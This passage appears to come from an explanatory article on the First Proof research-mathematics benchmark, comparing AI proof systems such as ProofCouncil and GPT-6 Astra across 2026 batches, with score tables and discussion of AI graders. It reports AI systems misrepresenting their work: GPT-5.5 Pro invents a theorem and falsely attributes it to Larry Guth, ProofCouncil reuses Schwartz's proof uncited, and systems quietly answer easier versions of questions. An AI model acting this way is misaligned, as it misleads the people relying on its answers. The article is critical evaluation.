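*ProofCouncil*'s developers leave Problem 6 out of their comparison, which lowers GPT-5.5 Pro's score from five to four. The organizers' October press release also seems to credit ProofCouncil with Problem 6. In it, First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model solved nine and seven problems, each two more than in June, which implies June scores of seven and five. Six and five are the better figures because they count only answers that the systems submitted.

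The best answer in June was ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5. The problem was to determine whether a system can have more than one long-run equilibrium if it follows a heat equation with random noise and an extremely concentrated push whenever the temperature is zero. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, using a different method from the human proof and obtaining a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

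No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which is about how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and deduced the answer from it. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature than the others, but were not necessarily harder. Blumberg had explained the February results similarly.

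### AI checkers still make mistakes

ProofCouncil uses GPT-5.5 Pro both to write proofs and to criticize them. Before returning an answer, it sends the proof to a new critic that has not seen the earlier discussion. On Problem 10, the regular critic accepted the proof at seven stages, but new critics rejected it every time. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete.

The critics were less reliable on other problems. They rejected every version of the answer to Problem 3, but the referees then passed the answer. They also accepted an answer to Problem 8 that the referees rejected. When the developers later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade the answer to Problem 8, it recommended only minor revisions, then changed to major revisions after seeing the human solution. An AI that can't solve a problem may therefore fail to notice that a key step is missing.

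This is a reason to be cautious about scores from AI graders. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness, Ansatz, passed all ten of the June problems and nine of the October ones. But these scores relied on an AI verifier, and one of the June passes was only a partial result. In a separate experiment, Ansatz's workers checked their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831. A new verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

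### October 2026

The third batch had five entrants. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists their base models, and *From Solvers to Research* gives the number of problems each one solved:

| System | Main base models | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested directly | 7 |
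| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Between them, the systems solved all ten problems. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, down from about $3,200 in June, and the direct test of OpenAI's model cost $36, down from $117. That is roughly $210 per solved problem for ProofCouncil and $5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

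A harness doesn't always improve on its base model. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than that model did with a single prompt. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of the individual results shows that only ProofCouncil solved the problems "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors". But it failed on "geodesic boundaries", which GPT-6 Astra solved directly.

The new scoring also addresses a problem from February, when a confident false proof and an admission of failure both counted as unsolved. Referees gave each answer a correctness score between −1 and 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as solved. A wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result received zero. The number of solved problems is therefore not a complete measure. Siege, for example, left some problems unanswered, which the new rules treat as better than submitting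 a false proof.

### Why the three scores are not on one scale

| | February | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Graders | Each question's author | Two or three referees per answer | About 30 referees in all |
| Standard for "solved" | The author's judgment | At most minor revisions | Average score of at least 0.5 |
| Models tested directly | 2 solved, by GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think together | 5 solved, by GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 solved, by GPT-6 Astra |
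| Best harness | None tested by the organizers | 6 solved, by ProofCouncil | 9 solved, by ProofCouncil |

The scores of two, five and seven for models tested directly come from different sets of problems, so they don't by themselves show steady progress. The October problems could have been easier for AI systems than the June ones, even though they allowed longer proofs. The standard for a correct answer also changed. On the other hand, a single system with one prompt might have scored lower than two in February.

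Chance could also explain some of the differences. If the underlying success rates were the same, a gap at least as large as two against seven would occur about 7 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples. For the gap between five in June and seven in October, the figure is about 65 percent. The scores alone are therefore fairly good evidence of improvement since February, but very weak evidence of improvement since June.

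The October reviewers also judged Humanize, the open-weight entrant, to be generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was tested in February. Every answer from Humanize, which is built on a model that anyone can download and run, contained major errors, and its run cost about $2,000. The comparison is only an overall impression, because GPT-5.2 Pro did not take the October test, and it covers only one harness built on one model. But it suggests that the February conclusion may still hold for mathematicians who can use only open-weight models.

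### Weaknesses that remain

Citations have improved since February but are still unreliable. The October referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. In June, the referees found a more serious form of the problem Kolda had noticed in the answers to Question 10. Problem 2 called for a variant of Richard Schwartz's theorem about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil's answer adapted parts of Schwartz's proof line by line, even using his labels for points, but never cited his paper. The answer passed because the mathematics was correct, but the organizers wrote that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a paper by a human author who did this.

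The explanations are often poor too. A third of ProofCouncil's October answers received negative average scores for exposition. Much like Hairer, Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* about AI proofs that hurry through the most interesting steps. Tao adds that a very polished proof can be hard to learn from. Human authors tend to write more carefully or apologetically where they struggled, which shows readers where to slow down.

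Systems also still replace a question with an easier one, as they did with Questions 2 and 3 in February. Before the June test, ProofCouncil's developers tried it on open problems from working mathematicians. Of the 21 answers that received feedback, five were complete solutions, but two solved easier versions of the problem. ProofCouncil's critic is unlikely to catch such mistakes, because it shares the author's reading of the question.

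AI systems now produce new results on open problems outside First Proof. OpenAI published ten in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) and released a larger collection in October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. AI systems succeed much less often when researchers choose the problems in advance and limit the cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 per problem to settle 68 open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none.
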